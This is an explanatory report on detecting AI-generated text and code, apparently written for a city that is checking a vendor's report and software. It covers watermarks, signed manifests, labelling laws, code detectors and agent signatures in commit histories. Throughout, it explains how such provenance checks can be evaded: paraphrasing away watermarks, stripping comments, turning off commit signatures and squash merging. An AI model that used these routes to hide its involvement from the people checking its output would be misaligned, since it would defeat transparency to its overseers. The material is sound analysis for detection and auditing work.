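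Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a model's 500-word passages and 40% of a consultant's. If that is the only difference, TV is 0.2, and a test on one passage has an AUC of 0.60. A 60-page report of 24,000 words has 48 such passages. On average, 29 would contain the phrase if the model wrote them and 19 if the consultant did. If the passages are independent, the AUC rises to 0.98, and flagging reports with 28 or more passages containing the phrase catches about 65% of generated reports at an FPR just under 1%.

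This calculation assumes that one source wrote the whole report. If a model wrote only four of the 48 passages, the expected count rises from 19.2 to 20.0, far too small a change to notice. The city would have to test the suspect chapter separately, and could then use only that chapter's passages.

Passages within one firm's report are also probably not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent text, but detection requires more text as the dependence grows stronger. In the extreme case, such as when a detector repeatedly flags the firm's house style, 48 passages provide no more evidence than one.

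The theory also describes an ideal detector, but a real one has no samples of how these consultants write without a model. If it misclassifies their house style as a model's, a longer report will increase its confidence in the wrong result. This is another reason to compare the report with the firm's older work.

The experiments in the reply broadly support its argument, though they used models from 2023 and earlier. Detection improved with length, even on paraphrased text, although paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%. In one test, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. Averaging two independent scores would normally raise it only to about 0.81, so the classifier probably gained from something besides the extra text.

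If a model wrote or polished the city's whole report, its 60 pages may well be enough to show it, but they may not be if consultants thoroughly rewrote a generated draft in their own words. The distance between that text and their usual writing could be as low as 0.02, and the city would then need about a hundred times as much text as at a distance of 0.2.

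## Watermarks and signed provenance records

A style detector infers where a text came from by how much it resembles other texts. A model's operator can instead mark the output deliberately, with a watermark in the wording or a signed record attached to the file, so that a later test only has to look for the mark. Either can be much firmer evidence of model use than style. The city's main difficulty is access, because the companies that mark text keep the keys needed to read the marks.

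### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes one of the simplest watermarking schemes. Before the model chooses each token, the program combines a secret key with the previous token to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list. The program then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token and draws the next token as usual.

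In the earlier example of "The dog chased", the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.66, "ball" 0.24 and "car" 0.10. If only "ball" is green and δ is 2, the probability of "ball" rises to 0.70. The set of green words depends on the preceding word, so the model doesn't consistently favor "ball". When one continuation is nearly certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the watermark changes the probabilities very little.

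Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If G of a text's T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.5. Someone writing without the key would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. The chance of a score that high without the watermark is roughly 1 in 90,000.

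Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which gives a calculated false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. With δ at 2, the test caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages from a small open model. Most of the passages it missed were highly predictable, and often contained text the model had memorized.

The tester can calculate this false positive rate without collecting any human writing, which isn't possible with a style detector. Because the lists are random, a writer who doesn't know the key should choose green-list tokens about half the time, whether they are a novelist, a procurement consultant or someone working in a second language.

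The calculation assumes that whether each token is green is independent of the others, and repeated phrases break that assumption. If "payment" happens to be green after "supplier", a report that contains "supplier payment" ninety times gets ninety green tokens from what is really one independent observation. Counting each pair of words only once removes most of this problem.

An advertised FPR can hold on average across keys but be too low for the one key that a company uses for everyone. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 keys on unwatermarked text at an advertised FPR of 1%. The green-list test kept to 1% on average, but around 10% of keys had an FPR above 1.5% on ordinary web text because common word pairs happened to be green under those keys. Tightening the cutoff to a calculated chance of 0.0025% brought every key's FPR below 1.5% and lowered the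 detection rate on 1,000-token passages only from 99.8% to 99.3%. The example with 130 green tokens would meet even that cutoff.

### SynthID-Text and tournament sampling

Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for its Claude models, chooses each word by scoring randomly drawn candidates. Suppose a model describing an invoice assigns "late" and "overdue" equal probability. The program draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities. It uses the watermarking key and the preceding few tokens to give every word a pseudorandom score, here 0 or 1, then chooses the candidate with the higher score, settling ties at random. If "late" scores 1 and "overdue" scores 0, "late" is chosen unless both draws were "overdue", so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. Elsewhere in the text the scores may be reversed. Averaged over all possible scores, each word keeps its original 50%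 probability, so the watermark can preserve the quality of the text. The real system runs more candidates through several rounds.

The simplest detector recomputes the scores and averages them. In this example, the average would be 0.625 for marked text and 0.5 for other text.

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) introduced SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature*. They compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings, which is good evidence that the watermark does not noticeably reduce quality. They also reported that SynthID-Text had a higher detection rate than existing methods on several publicly available models, at a false positive rate of 1%.

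Independent tests suggest that detection depends heavily on length. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version on two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. At a false positive rate of 1%, the averaging detector caught 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. Dao and colleagues used a different setup and caught about 98% of 1,000-token passages. A 60-page report is far longer than any of these passages.

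The calculated FPR applies only to the averaging detector. Google also released a trained detector, and Dao and colleagues suspect that the companies use a version of it, though they could not confirm this. The trained detector has no formula for its FPR, so its threshold has to be set on a sample of unmarked text. Like a style detector, it can then have a much higher FPR on other kinds of text. With the threshold set for an FPR of 1% on web pages, it wrongly flagged over a third of unmarked Python code, averaged across keys. At that rate, the likelihood ratio of a flag can't exceed 3, even if the detector catches all marked code. A city that receives a positive result from a provider should ask which detector produced it and what text the provider used to set the threshold.

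### Who can run the test

Anthropic marks text from its supported Claude models worldwide, and users can't turn the watermark off. The supported models now include many released before the marking began, such as Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*). Google has marked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. OpenAI's own method, textGrain, applies to eligible output in the European Union, and customers elsewhere who use the models through the API can opt in (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). A consultant who uses ChatGPT outside the EU will therefore usually get unmarked text.

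Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Eligible applicants include regulators, journalists, independent researchers, educational organizations and some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. A city checking a supplier's report doesn't obviously fit any of these groups. OpenAI is also starting with researchers and approved organizations, according to Begeek's *OpenAI va filigraner les textes générés par ChatGPT en Europe* (2026). Nemecek and colleagues found no public tool that could test the deployed systems. Byrne's *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early watermark while working at OpenAI, was still disappointed in December by the lack of effective public tools.

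The city can't solve this problem by studying a model's answers. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used only prompts and responses to test whether Claude Fable 5.1 had a watermark, as Anthropic says it does. A published test found no sign of one in any of ten initial configurations. A redesigned test did find a pattern, but the model had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. The city has only one report to examine, whereas Desyatirikov could query the model thousands of times.

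If a provider ran the test for the city, a positive result would show that its model had probably processed the text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Text that Claude only checked for grammar may contain too few marked words to detect. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word, even if consultants wrote the original. Anthropic also says that the watermark doesn't identify the user, so it couldn't show whether the vendor's staff, a subcontractor or someone at city hall had used the model.

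### Why code carries a weak watermark

A watermark can only be embedded where more than one next token is plausible. After the opening of a standard loop in a programming language, the next several tokens are almost fixed, and changing one would often break the program. In a tournament, where the key is used to pick between candidate tokens, both candidates would then be the same, so the key would not affect the output. Comments and variable names can carry more of the watermark because they can be worded in more ways.

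Nemecek and colleagues tested a watermark detector on 364 programming problems, with ten solutions to each. Its AUC was 0.55 and 0.57 for the two models, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for prose. Between 25% and 31% of the solutions were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told those apart.

The solutions were also short, and for one of the models, fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens. The city's matching program is probably much longer, and its comments might add up to a detectable signal, but these results don't show that they would. For now, a negative watermark test on a repository would provide almost no evidence about who wrote the code.

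### Signed manifests

Content Credentials are records that follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software that makes or edits a file writes a manifest, a set of statements about where the file came from and what the software did to it. It also computes a hash, a short digest that changes if the content changes, and uses a private key to sign the statements and the hash together. The signer is normally the company behind the software, not the person using it. Anyone can check the signature with the company's public certificate, and the check fails if someone has altered the statements or the content.

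The signature protects a manifest from forgery but not from removal. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ways a manifest can be lost. Copying a paragraph out of a chat window also leaves any manifest behind, because the manifest is attached to a file, not to the text. A commit trailer, another kind of provenance record, is a line in a code repository that may name an AI tool as co-author, and people can delete it too.

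Manifests will help the city more with images than with text. Anthropic attaches them to supported file types such as PNG, JPEG and SVG, and offers a free checker. OpenAI has a public tool that looks for manifests and watermarks in images and audio from its own products. If the consultants supplied their charts as separate files, checking them would take minutes. A valid manifest would show that an AI company's product had made or processed a chart, but not how the surrounding text was written.

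### Legal duties to mark output

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to make their output machine-detectable, and it expressly covers text. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, gave systems already on the market until December 2. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input are exempt. About 190 organizations signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the requirement, but only 82 signed its section on marking, according to GeekWire.

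The provider must mark the model's output whatever the customer does with it, so the duty covers text that ends up in a business deliverable. For very short text, however, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the code's drafters discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, with the major providers. The invoice service returns a supplier, a date and an amount, which is far too little text to carry a readable watermark.

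Article 50 doesn't require the consultants to tell the city anything about a privately delivered report. Its separate duty to disclose generated text applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, with an exemption if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That exemption would probably apply if the report appeared on the city's website.

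California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date to August 2, 2026. The Act doesn't cover text, so it could help the city check the report's illustrations but not its sentences or the matching program.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, cover text. Online services must add visible labels to the output of chatbots and writing tools, among other things, and hidden labels to the metadata of generated files. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if it explains the user's own labelling duties and keeps a log. The measures require users to declare generated content when they publish it online, but not when they give a report to a client. A file exported from a Chinese service could still carry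 a label when it reaches the city, but the label would be lost if someone copied the plain text into a new document.

### Whether an unmarked text clears the vendor

Many generated texts never had a watermark. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the sampling program and can leave the watermark out, although GaussMark, a research method, makes the watermark harder to disable by putting the key into the model's weights. Other text comes from services that don't mark their output, or from before marking began. Anthropic also warns that six of its older marked models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably watermark their output if a customer changes the temperature or certain other sampling settings.

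Suppose the city gained access to one provider's detector, that provider's models wrote 40% of all generated reports, and the detector caught 90% of those. It would catch only 36% of all generated reports, so a negative result would not rule out that the vendor had used generative AI.

Rewriting lowers the detection rate further, though long texts are resistant. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text in which every token is green. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 tokens red, because each change also reshuffles the list for the next token. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z of 6.3. Deployed watermarks are much weaker, and short passages lose them easily. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target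 false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. A thorough paraphrase, by hand or with a humanizer, can remove the signal altogether.

A 24,000-word report has about 32,000 tokens. If rewriting left only 52% of them green, z would still be about 7.2, while the same share in a 200-token passage would give 0.6. Length also magnifies the effect of any bias in the key. If the consultants' ordinary phrases made 51% of their tokens green, a report of that length written without AI would score 3.6. A provider testing a long report should use a strict cutoff and can check the key for bias by testing the firm's older reports.

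A missing watermark can sometimes count against a vendor's account. If the consultants said they wrote the whole report in French and used a current Claude model to translate it, the English text should carry a strong watermark. A negative result from Anthropic's detector would then suggest that they used something else or heavily rewrote the translation.

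## Recognising generated code from the code itself

Watermarks are so weak in code that the city, if it has only the source files, has to judge the matching program by its style: the names, the comments, the layout and the way each problem is solved. Style is a weaker guide to authorship in code than in prose, because the fixed syntax that leaves little room for a watermark also limits what a programmer can vary. Many teams also run a formatter, such as Black or Prettier, which standardises spacing and line breaks and so removes personal habits.

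People and models also draw on the same material. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, suggest that different models write similar code partly because they all learned from GitHub and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Human programmers copy from both sites too.

The hardest problem is probably that most files now have mixed authorship. A programmer accepts a suggested function, changes two lines of it and types the next function by hand. Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, note that almost all earlier test collections used snippets written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. To build a more realistic collection, they took human-written Python files and had a model replace selected parts with descriptions of what the code did, then write new code from the descriptions. They tested two existing detectors,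 and the best F1 score for classifying single lines was 0.56. A detector would get that score if, for example, it caught 56% of the AI-written lines and 56% of the lines it flagged were AI-written.

### The token likelihood ratio

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, designed a detector for mixed files. They started with a small open code model and made two versions of it, one tuned on about 6,000 machine-written files and the other on about 6,000 human-written ones. Both versions read the file under test and give a probability for each token. The token's score is

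s = log p_machine − log p_human

A positive score means that the token is more probable under the machine-tuned version. Take the line `matched_invoices = []`, with invented probabilities and each part treated as one token:

| Token | Machine-tuned | Human-tuned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matched_invoices` | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| `=` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| `[]` | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The scores add up to 1.61, which means that the whole line is five times as probable under the machine-tuned version. The equals sign adds nothing, since both versions expect it. If the file's only other line, `tmp = r[3]`, has six tokens that add up to −1.20, the file's total is 0.41 over nine tokens, a mean of about 0.05. Xu and colleagues flag a file when its mean exceeds about 0.012, the level that 1% of their human development files exceeded. (Nine tokens are far too few to trust.)

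This ratio compares how probable the wording is under two models. It is not the likelihood ratio of a flag, which depends on the detector's measured error rates.

The subtraction is essential because it removes the code's baseline predictability. The machine-tuned version's probabilities alone gave an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing, while the ratio gave 0.84.

Averaging scores over a file can still hide a short insertion. Suppose a model wrote 50 of a file's 1,000 tokens, and those 50 have a mean score of 0.30 while the other 950 average −0.05. The file's mean is −0.03, well below the threshold. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second network that reads the scores in blocks of eight lines, along with the surrounding blocks, and estimates the probability that a model wrote each block. They then average over the blocks to score the file. Another version does the same for single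 lines.

### Whole files and mixed files

The main test used 2,541 human files and 11,773 files in which a model had written or changed some part. To make the basic kind of generated file, one model summarised a human file as a specification and another wrote a new file from the specification alone. The models that wrote the files were recent and included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The "ordinary classifier" uses the same base model and training files as the token ratio but learns to label code directly.

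| What the model did | Files | Fast-DetectGPT | Ordinary classifier | Token ratio | Eight-line blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the file from a specification | 2,541 | 0.2% | 61.1% | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| The same, with models not used in training | 2,541 | 0.2% | 48.0% | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| Rewrote the file after seeing the original | 1,996 | 0.2% | 50.8% | 74.2% | 65.9% |
| Restructured parts of the file in place | 1,899 | 0.4% | 17.8% | 31.3% | 30.9% |
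| Completed a file that a person had begun | 1,496 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 12.0% | 25.5% |
| Filled gaps inside a human file | 1,300 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 11.2% |
| Average of the six | | 0.8% | 30.5% | 47.1% | 48.4% |

The six likelihood methods in the test, including Fast-DetectGPT, caught on average between 0.3% and 0.9% of the files, no more than flagging 1% of files at random would have caught. These methods rely on generated code being more predictable than human code. But on the files that models wrote or rewrote in full, Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was below 0.4, so it tended to rate the human files as more machine-like. One possible reason is that the reference model had been trained on many of the human files, which came from public repositories. Reversing the scores did not produce a usable detector.

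The more human code remains in a file, the harder it is to detect the model's part. Among the three mixed kinds, the block version detected 11% of files where a model had written less than a fifth of the lines and 48% of those where it had written at least four-fifths. This is partly because the human lines dilute the evidence. A model that continues someone's code also adopts that person's names and layout, which makes the inserted lines weaker evidence.

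Comments carry much of the signal. When Xu and colleagues removed them, the token ratio's detection rate fell from 47% to 21%, so a vendor could halve the city's chances of detecting generated code by stripping the comments before delivery. Erasing all indentation and blank lines lowered the AUC by only 0.035, which suggests that formatters have a limited effect on detection. However, removing the comments lowered the AUC by the same amount, so formatters could reduce detection at a strict threshold by more than the AUC suggests.

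Xu and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound, because the mixed files came from few models and prompts. The false positive results are more reassuring. Using the same thresholds as on the development files, different versions of the detector flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022.

The rate varied by programming language. It was below 0.4% for Python in every version, but one version flagged 4.3% of files in Dart, a language used mainly for mobile apps, and another flagged 3.3% of those in Objective-C. The Dart figure is based on only 11 flagged files out of 255, so the true rate could be half or nearly double that.

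### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Many published detectors have near-perfect scores, but usually on code much like their training data. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, built a test of two million samples from 77 models to measure what happens elsewhere. They trained detectors on solutions to algorithmic exercises in Python, Java and C++, then varied the language and the purpose of the code. They report macro F1, which averages the F1 score for human code and the F1 score for generated code. These are the averages across detectors:

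| | Languages used in training | New languages |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic exercises | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Research code and general software | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Random guessing scored 0.46 on the full test, so the trained detectors were far worse than guessing on research code and general software. The city's matching program is general software. The detectors' scores fell less when code was in a new programming language than when it was written for a new purpose, presumably because exercise solutions are short and have few comments in any language.

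SemEval-2026 Task 13, a public competition, posed much the same problem. ACL's *SemEval-2026 Task 13* gives the example of a system trained on competitive programming that has to identify generated code in GitHub repositories. About 91% of the training samples were in Python. The following macro F1 scores come from Chauhan and Nur's entry and from two versions of the one that Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) describe in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*:

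| System | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, 72-billion-parameter model | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| Chauhan and Nur | 0.993 | 0.845 |

The three are almost indistinguishable on familiar code. Chauhan and Nur's 0.845 may not be comparable with the other results because it probably comes from a different sample. They break their errors down by class, which requires the test labels, and the organisers kept the official ones private. Ispas and Nisioi (*Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, 2026) scored 0.737 on the official test, placing sixth of 81 teams.

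When these detectors fail on unfamiliar code, they mostly flag human work as generated. Chauhan and Nur's system caught 94% of the generated samples but also flagged 24% of the human ones, so a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of only about 4. In AICD Bench's binary test, all the detectors misclassified some of the same human samples as generated, but every generated sample was caught by at least one detector. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) raised its score from 0.48 to 0.70 without retraining, by flagging a sample only when the model's confidence that it was machine-written was 100%.

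Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by training on repository code and setting a strict threshold on human-written files, but their detector misses much of the AI-involved code in unfamiliar material. On DroidCollection, which AICD Bench extends, their best version caught 14.5% of the AI-involved samples without retraining, at a false positive rate of 1%. After training on examples from DroidCollection, it caught 94%.

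New generators may be less of a problem than new kinds of code. The token ratio worked equally well on code from models absent from its training data, although the ordinary classifier's detection rate fell from 61% to 48%. Some generators are much harder to detect than others. AICD Bench also tests whether detectors can identify the family of models that wrote a sample, and the best detector misclassified 48% of the StarCoder family's code as human-written, compared with 0.6% of OpenAI's. The StarCoder models were trained mainly on public human code, and several were not later trained as assistants. All 77 generators date from 2025 or earlier, so the models a vendor uses today would be new to any detector trained on the collection.

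### Misleading examples

Chauhan and Nur give two short examples of their detector's mistakes. A person wrote a function whose entire body was

`return sorted(arr)[:n//2]`

and the detector called it machine-generated. GPT-4 wrote a function that adds up a list of numbers in a plain loop, with a comment beside `total = 0` to say that this initialises the total, and the detector called it human. The explanation Chauhan and Nur offer is that terse code looks like a model's efficiency, while heavy commenting looks like a tutorial written by a person.

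That explanation conflicts with other evidence. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) finds that likely AI-generated code has more comments than matched human code, and Xu and colleagues' detector depends heavily on comments. Orel and colleagues found similar false positives on very short programs and attribute them to a lack of evidence, which seems to explain the first example better. A city employee who relied on the rule "many comments means AI" might be right more often than not, but would accuse any programmer who documents code carefully.

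Variable names are just as unreliable. In AICD Bench, names such as `answer`, `result` and `index` were associated with model-written code, and `li`, `pos` and `cur` with human-written code. The human samples include many solutions written quickly for programming contests. Developers at a consultancy whose coding standard requires descriptive names would use names like `answer` and `result` without any help from a model.

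Boilerplate, the routine code that a program needs, also causes false positives. Orel and colleagues show a small Java class, written by a person to store an error number, that none of the detectors recognised as human-written.

### What a flag on the city's repository justifies

Suppose the matching program has 300 Python files and the city runs the eight-line-block version of Xu and colleagues' detector. That version flagged 0.30% of the older human-written Python files, so the city should expect about one flag even if nobody used a model. With 300 Dart files, where the rate was 3.5%, it should expect ten or eleven. A single flagged Python file is therefore reason to read the file and perhaps ask the vendor about it, but not much more.

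Sixty flagged files would be strong evidence that the vendor had used a model, unless the files share something that triggers the detector, such as a template. The city should first exclude open-source libraries that the vendor copied into the repository, because other people wrote them. It should also exclude files generated by non-AI tools. Orel and colleagues filtered such files out of AICD Bench, so its error rates do not cover them. As with the report, the city should test the vendor's older work.

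Even sixty correct flags would not show how much of the program a model wrote. If the programmers had a model write whole files from specifications, the detection rate is 74% and the formula for estimating a share gives about 27% of files. If the model completed files that people had begun, the detection rate is 25.5% and the estimate is 78%. If it only filled gaps, the formula gives 181%, which is impossible, so gap-filling alone could not explain the result at these error rates. A correctly flagged file may also contain anything from one inserted function to entirely generated code.

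A pass on one file is weak evidence that no model was used. It would lower the probability that a model filled gaps in the file from 50% to about 47%, that a model completed the file from 50% to about 43%, and that a model wrote the whole file from a specification from 50% to about 21%. No flags in the whole repository would be more informative. If a model had filled gaps in 30 of the files and the detector's misses were independent, it would miss all 30 about 3% of the time. However, the misses are unlikely to be independent when the same programmers wrote the files.

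Trends in detector results need the same caution. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran several detectors on repositories from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share of code flagged as generated fell in active projects. Programmers' use of models grew over those years, so the detectors were probably missing more of the newer models' code or wrongly flagging a lot of the older human-written code.

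The location of the flags can also mislead. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied a detector to 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found AI code concentrated in tests, documentation and boilerplate, with the core logic mostly human. Programmers may well use models that way, but detectors also tend to flag human boilerplate, which would produce some of the same pattern. If the city's flags fall mostly on such files, it should not conclude that people wrote the matching rules.

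Highlights on individual lines are much less reliable than a flag on a whole file. On human-written files from before 2022, Xu and colleagues' line version wrongly highlighted 17% of lines, or about 35 lines in a 200-line file. The block version wrongly highlighted about 10% of eight-line blocks. Averaging over a file removes most of these errors, so the share of human-written files wrongly flagged stays below 1%.

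A highlight's usefulness depends on how the programmer used the model. When the model had completed a file, about 80% of the highlighted lines were AI-written, compared with 52% of all lines. When it had filled gaps in a file, the figures were 63% and 45%. When it had restructured a file, typically changing two lines at a time, they were 39% and 33%, so picking lines at random would have been nearly as good. The percentages for highlighted lines are calculated from the detection rates and F1 scores that Xu and colleagues report.

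The city can therefore reasonably start by asking the vendor about a long run of highlighted lines at the end of a flagged file, but scattered highlights are not worth raising. The city also shouldn't add up the highlights and claim that a model wrote 17% of the program, because the detector would probably highlight about that share of a program with no AI code.

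## Evidence in commit histories and repositories

The city can learn much more about who wrote the matching program if the vendor hands over the program's history as well as its files. Most programmers keep their code in Git, which stores each saved change as a commit, with an author's name and email address, a date and a short message. A coding agent runs a language model in a loop so that the model can edit files, run tests and fix its own mistakes. Many agents also make commits and sign them. A signature is far stronger evidence of model use than code style, but signatures are optional, so their absence is weak evidence that nobody used an agent.

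### Four kinds of trace

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents and sorted them into four types. The examples below come from their December 2024 snapshot. The last column gives the share of matches they judged genuine when they checked samples from April 2026 by hand.

| Trace | Example | Genuine matches |
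|---|---|---|
| A bot account, with its own name and email address | OpenHands: 7,972 commits | 100% of 92 |
| A signature in the commit message | Replit: 385,668 commits | 91% of 95 |
| A tag in a developer's name, such as "(aider)" | Aider: 25,215 commits by 355 developers | 87% of 38 |
| A configuration file only | Cursor: 28,909 projects, no signed commits | 92% of 50 |

A signature in a commit message is often a trailer, a line at the end that might, for example, name Claude as co-author. The results of name searches need to be checked by hand because some human programmers are called Claude.

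City staff who look for only one type of trace, such as a bot's name in the list of authors, can miss nearly all of a coding agent's commits. In the October 2025 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by searching for both bot accounts and message signatures. Searching for the bot account alone would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Nearly all the others were under developers' own names, with Claude mentioned only in the commit message. The total is a minimum, because it excludes commits whose signatures someone had removed.

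Some agents leave their traces in pull requests rather than in commits. A pull request is a proposal, made on a site such as GitHub, to merge changes into a project. A separate dataset has 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. They attribute the gap to squash merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and can erase the agent's signature. The hosting site stores the pull requests, so an ordinary copy of the Git repository doesn't include them.

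A genuine signature shows that an agent took part in a commit, but not always that it wrote the code. Of 146 genuine message signatures, 139 were on commits that an agent had written or formatted throughout. The other seven were on commits that a person had written and credited partly to an agent.

### What a configuration file shows

Agents read files with names like `CLAUDE.md` or `.cursorrules` for instructions on how to build and test the program and what conventions to follow. Such a file shows that someone set the repository up for an agent, but a programmer might have added it and then written everything by hand, or copied it in with a project template.

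Khosravani and Mockus found 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in the April 2026 snapshot, and 63.6% of them also had at least one commit signed by Claude. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) found agent commits in 1,219 (56%) of 2,168 repositories with files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. The remaining projects may have used agents without signing the work, so both percentages are lower limits on actual use.

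The contents of these files can reveal more than their presence. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Much?* that Claude Code's settings file has an option to turn off signatures in commits. If the city found signatures turned off in the delivered repository's settings file, it would know that the vendor had set up an agent and why the history might show no sign of it. The `.gitignore` file, which lists files that Git should leave out, can also name an agent's files even when they are missing from the repository. An instruction file that programmers revised forty times is better evidence of regular use than one nobody touched after the first day.

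A file called `AGENTS.md` doesn't identify the tool, because dozens of agents read it. `AGENTS.md` and similar files configure only the programmers' tools, so they don't make the accompanying program depend on a model.

### Signatures can be switched off

*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn off its trailer. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in each of three consecutive releases. A vendor's commits could therefore carry trailers in March and none in May even if its programmers had not changed how they worked.

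Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute much like one the city might have. A pull request to an open-source media player changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits had an agent's signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines as they typed. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the repository contained nothing that could show who was right.

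### Detecting agents without their signatures

Horikawa and colleagues also tested whether a detector could recognise agent commits with their signatures removed. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories, about 170,000 of them signed by one of five agents. They then deleted signatures, links to tools and standard templates, and replaced any remaining tool names. They trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, where agents had made 5.9% of the commits.

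| What the detector used | ROC AUC | Agent commits caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 measurements of the message and code | 0.792 | 47% | 18% |
| Words in the message and code change | 0.859 | 50% | 33% |
| Words in the message only | 0.859 | 53% | 32% |
| Words in the code change only | 0.716 | 39% | 15% |

The best precision was 0.332, so even that detector was wrong about two of every three commits it flagged. An AUC of 0.859 is compatible with this because AUC doesn't depend on how rare agent commits are. Of every 1,000 commits in the test, agents made about 59 and people made 941. The detector caught 29 of the agent commits and wrongly flagged about 59 of the human ones, a false positive rate of 6.3%. On average, an agent commit scored above 86% of the human commits, but the other 14% amounts to about 133 commits, more than twice the number of agent commits.

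A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that an agent made the commit by about eight. If agents had made half of the vendor's commits and the error rates stayed the same, 89% of the flagged commits would be by agents. In the test, reviewing only the most suspicious commits didn't help much, since agents had made only 32% of the commits that the 32-measurement detector scored in the top 1%.

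#### Message length and change size

Most of the signal came from the length of the agents' commit messages. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. The 32-measurement detector's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645 without its measurements of the message. A detector that used only the message's word count and the numbers of lines and files changed reached 0.789.

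When Horikawa and colleagues compared agent and human commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the AUC dropped from 0.786 to 0.543 for Claude Code, which is close to guessing, and from 0.824 to 0.692 for Copilot. A vendor could probably remove much of the signal by telling its agents to write one-line messages, and the detector is likely to wrongly flag a programmer who explains every change carefully. Asking a language model to judge the commits did not clearly improve detection. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, shown 16 labelled examples, had an AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.783 for the 32-measurement detector.

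Comparing a vendor's commits with its older ones is good practice with text detectors but less reliable with commit histories, because the commit messages people write themselves have grown longer since 2020. When Horikawa and colleagues used human commits from 2023 and 2024 for comparison, the AUC rose to 0.841, presumably because the detector was partly distinguishing commits by date.

#### New agents and later months

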